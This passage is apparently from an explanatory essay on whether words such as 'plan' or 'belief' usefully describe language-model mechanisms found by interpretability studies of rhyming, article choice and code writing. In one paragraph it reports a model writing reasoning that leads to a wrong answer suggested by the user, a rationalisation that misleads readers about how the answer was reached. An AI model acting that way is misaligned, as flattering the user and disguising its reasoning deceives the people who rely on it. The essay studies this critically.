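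Another assumption of the relabelling argument is that a network has one correct division into parts. Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect this, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature found for a concept may be only one of many representations of it. The argument is harder to state if several diagrams describe the same output equally well, because "planned" then can't simply be another name for one of them. The word might instead refer to what the diagrams have in common, for example that a state at the newline fixed the ending and shaped the words before it.

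The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein take a middle position on belief. They argue that a state can meet the requirements for belief to varying degrees, and that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. By the same reasoning, "plan" could be a useful description of Haiku's "rabbit" state, and more than just a new name for it, even if it isn't exactly right.

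### How much of the agreement is built in

The charge of circularity has some basis in how researchers define their terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature for a concept as a structure in the activations that predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. By definition, then, a "rabbit" feature has some effect on rabbits in the text. Nainani and colleagues assume that a feature that directly promotes a word is "thinking" about that word (their quotation marks). They also introduce planning as the use of "intentional processes" to guide the text, but their formal criteria do not include intention. A reader who remembers only that a model "plans" may think the result shows more than the criteria tested.

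But defining what counts as planning leaves open whether any model plans, and researchers have often found that a model doesn't. Gemma 2 2B failed Nainani and colleagues' criteria on the carrot couplet, and Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models used the newline for its rhymes. They also ran controls that could have exposed a false positive. When they replaced the activations at the rhyme word with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, the target rhyme almost never appeared. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field, and the studies of rhyme meet that requirement reasonably well.

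The labels in the Haiku study also don't assume the conclusion. "Rabbit" describes what the feature responds to in ordinary text and is not a mental word. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the interventions. If we apply McDermott's remedy and call the feature F1, suppressing F1 at the newline still replaces "like a starving rabbit" with "a powerful habit". F1 would also still respond to rabbits in other texts, though its name would no longer remind us of that.

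An addition feature from the same study provides a stronger test of a label. Lindsey and colleagues found it in the graph for 36 + 59, where it seemed to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They then noticed that it was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was active just where the model had to write that year.

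If the label was right, replacing this feature with one for 9 + 9 should change the last digit from 5 to 8, and the model did write 1998. The choice of label could not have guaranteed this result, because the label came from simple sums and the test used a bibliography.

Other labels may be less reliable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) concludes that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical. It also points out that networks seem to learn some concepts that people don't have, so a familiar label may be only the nearest word. The "rabbit" feature could have responded mainly to the letters in "rabbit". The injected line that ended in "hare" is evidence against this, because "hare" is close to "rabbit" in meaning but shares almost none of its spelling.

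*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a method for automating the labeling, so researchers may soon not have to choose labels by hand. A language model has no stake in whether Haiku plans, but it learned to describe things from human writing, so its labels may be biased toward familiar human concepts for the same reasons that people's are. Automation would mainly help by letting researchers settle the labels for thousands of prompts before anyone runs an intervention.

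The circularity charge is partly right. Hanna and Ameisen write that the Haiku study inspired their two conditions for planning, so it is unsurprising that Haiku meets them, and this is not independent evidence that it plans. The conditions are a more independent test of other models, and the results for those models have been mixed.

### Predicting lines that nobody has traced

We can test whether "Haiku plans its rhymes" adds anything to a description of the circuit by asking what it predicts about a poem whose circuit nobody has seen. The carrot graph gives no direct information about a couplet that begins with a line about bread. Someone who thinks Haiku plans will expect to find a feature for a word such as "head" or "instead" at the newline, and will expect suppressing it to change the middle of the second line. So far, Lindsey and colleagues have found such features in only about half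 of the poems they investigated.

Someone who thinks mental words only rename the mechanism can reply that a general causal statement would work just as well as the mental description: "At the newline, Haiku represents a word that rhymes with the last one and uses that representation to choose the words in between." This statement is a better alternative to the mental description than a description of any single circuit.

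A poem whose third line has to rhyme with the first, and whose fourth has to rhyme with the second, would show whether the two differ. In the carrot couplet, the rhyme information came from the word just before the newline. If the same pattern applied here, the newline before the third line would hold words that rhyme with the second line. If Haiku plans its rhymes, that newline should instead hold words that rhyme with the first line.

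The carrot graph can't settle whether the model plans its rhymes or just carries the latest sound forward, because it doesn't show why the newline drew on that particular word. Lindsey and colleagues report no test that would show this. If the newline turned out to hold rhymes for the second line, "plans its rhymes" would be too generous a description.

Changing the causal statement to "Haiku represents the word that the poem needs next" would give the right prediction for both rhyme schemes. But the new statement identifies the state by its role in the poem instead of its place in a circuit. People use "plan" in much the same way, so the disagreement would then be mostly about which word to use.

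### One word for several mechanisms

A mental description can also be useful because it covers mechanisms whose details have little in common. "It chose a later word and wrote towards it" describes how Haiku wrote its couplet, but also how Gemma 2 2B wrote a Python program in a study by Nainani and colleagues. The program had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first line of code. The model then wrote "digits", the name of the list it was about to sort. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began with "max" instead, never wrote "sort" and produced a program that failed its tests. The idea of a plan helped the researchers find this, which a diagram of Haiku's rhyme features would not have done.

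Maar and colleagues found something similar inside one model. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model chooses "a" or "an" before its answer to a question. A different head in a later layer seems particularly important for that choice. They describe the circuits as similar in shape but different in detail. Hanna and Ameisen also describe a recurring pattern in which features for a planned word activate other features that prepare the text for it. On this reading, "plan" names what the circuits share, much as "clock" applies to machines with either pendulums or quartz crystals.

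The same studies also support a less favourable view, that the word "plan" hides differences that matter. Hanna and Ameisen call the planning abilities of these models "piecemeal". Qwen3 14B chooses "an" to suit "accountant" but shows little sign of writing a line to suit its rhyme. It also did less well in Spanish, where it had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). The features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't determine the article. Someone who knew only that Qwen3 14B "plans" would probably expect it to manage all three tasks.

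Both readings are partly right, and together they suggest that it is safer to describe a specific behavior than a general ability. "This model plans" is a poor description because it implies a general ability that the evidence doesn't support. "This model chose its article to suit a noun it had not yet written" is much safer, and it still covers several possible circuits. People's abilities are uneven too, and we don't assume that someone who is good at chess plans their holidays well. But we have a lifetime's experience of which abilities go together in people, and very little of which go together in language models.

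Ordinary mental words can also distinguish cases that the causal definitions group together. Maar and colleagues count it as implicit planning when a user suggests a wrong answer and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. As in the couplet, the model has the ending early and writes the middle to reach it. Most people would call the couplet planning and the reasoning rationalisation, because readers expect reasoning to be what led to the answer, whereas nobody expects the middle of a line of verse to justify its rhyme. Readers can therefore learn from the word "rationalised" that they shouldn't trust the reasoning, which they can't learn from the causal description alone. If mental words only renamed mechanisms, two cases with the same causal structure should get the same name.

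### Which changes should affect the line

A good description of a couplet should also let someone predict which changes will affect it. Suppose the first line were "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it". The rhyme sound is the same, but "habit" now suits the line much better than "rabbit". If Haiku plans an ending that both rhymes and makes sense, "habit" should become the stronger candidate at the newline, and the second line should suit "habit" from its first words. Changing "He" to "She" should make little difference. A person can make these predictions from the description, but someone who used only the circuit would have to compute a new graph.

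In other respects, the mental description is misleading. A person who plans to end a line on "rabbit" usually keeps the word in mind until they reach it, so a distraction halfway through might well change the ending. In Haiku, the "rabbit" features acted only at the newline. The plan, if it was one, worked more like a note at the start of the line that the model could look back at.

The choice between "a" and "an" shows a similar limit. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the default article, "a", hardly depended on the noun, although both articles should depend on it if a model plans the noun and then picks the article to suit it. When a model correctly wrote "an", a larger share of the influence in its graph ran through the noun features than when it got the article wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

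These failures count against the accuracy of the mental description, but also against the claim that it is only a name. If "planned" meant only what the circuit does, the word couldn't lead anyone to a false expectation about the circuit.

### Thermostats and speakers

Some mental words do add nothing. The online post *Making the "stance" explicit* gives the example of a thermometer that "wants" to track the temperature, which its author finds unnecessarily complicated. A thermostat is a slightly harder case, because it acts on the room. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating, we could say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 18. But the rule "heating on below 20, off above" gives the same prediction in fewer words. "Wants" can also mislead, because someone who wants a warm room might close the window if the heating breaks, and a thermostat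 won't.

We could also say that the thermostat wants a warm room, or that it wants to rest whenever the room is warm enough, and no ordinary observation would favour one description over the other. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and notes that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. For Haiku's couplet, by contrast, we would expect an injected word to appear in different places depending on whether it is a planned ending or only a topic.

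Some mental words are also more useful than others. According to the post, it helps a lot to describe base models, which have had only their initial training, as having beliefs, but not much to describe them as having goals. Saying that a base model "wants to minimise its prediction error" adds nothing to saying that its developers trained it to do so. Similarly, in the couplet, saying that Haiku planned to write "rabbit" helps to predict the middle of the line, but saying that it wanted to write "rabbit" helps to predict nothing more.

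Even "belief" may predict less in a language model than in a person. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The paper still finds the intentional stance helpful in practice, and adds that, on this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but is not necessary. If so, "belief" can't be just a name for such a representation, because a system could have the belief without the representation.

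Research on human speech shows that a mental description can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism. In 1951, the psychologist Karl Lashley proposed that several responses become active together and that something else puts them in order, rather than each action triggering the next. Slips of the tongue support this view. Someone who says "a leading list" instead of "a reading list" has produced the first sound of "list" too early, which could hardly happen if they chose each word only on reaching it. Lashley's proposal also fits the carrot couplet fairly well, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began.

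Maar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002), which timed people as they gave the answers to sums in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Harder sums made people start later, which suggests that they worked out the number before speaking. If they had worked it out only when they reached it, they should have slowed down partway through the sentence. Under a deadline, harder sums also made the sentence itself take longer, so speakers were now doing some of the calculation as they spoke. Ferreira and Swets could distinguish planning from improvisation, and find a mixture of the two, without tracing neural circuits.

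Timing does not provide the same evidence about language models, because every token takes the same amount of computation, so researchers have to look for other signs in the text. Williams and colleagues recommend using experiments to map unexpected behaviour in unusual cases and look for patterns in how a system fails. The choice of "an" before an unwritten noun is one such sign, and Maar and colleagues look for another with their regeneration test.

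Psychologists used "plan" to predict when people would hesitate and what mistakes they would make, and they could still do so if someone traced the neurons involved. They can also apply the word to speakers whose brains nobody has examined. Researchers found the mechanism in Haiku on a few prompts before they had made many such predictions, so they have less evidence of how reliably they can use the word to predict what Haiku will do on the next poem.
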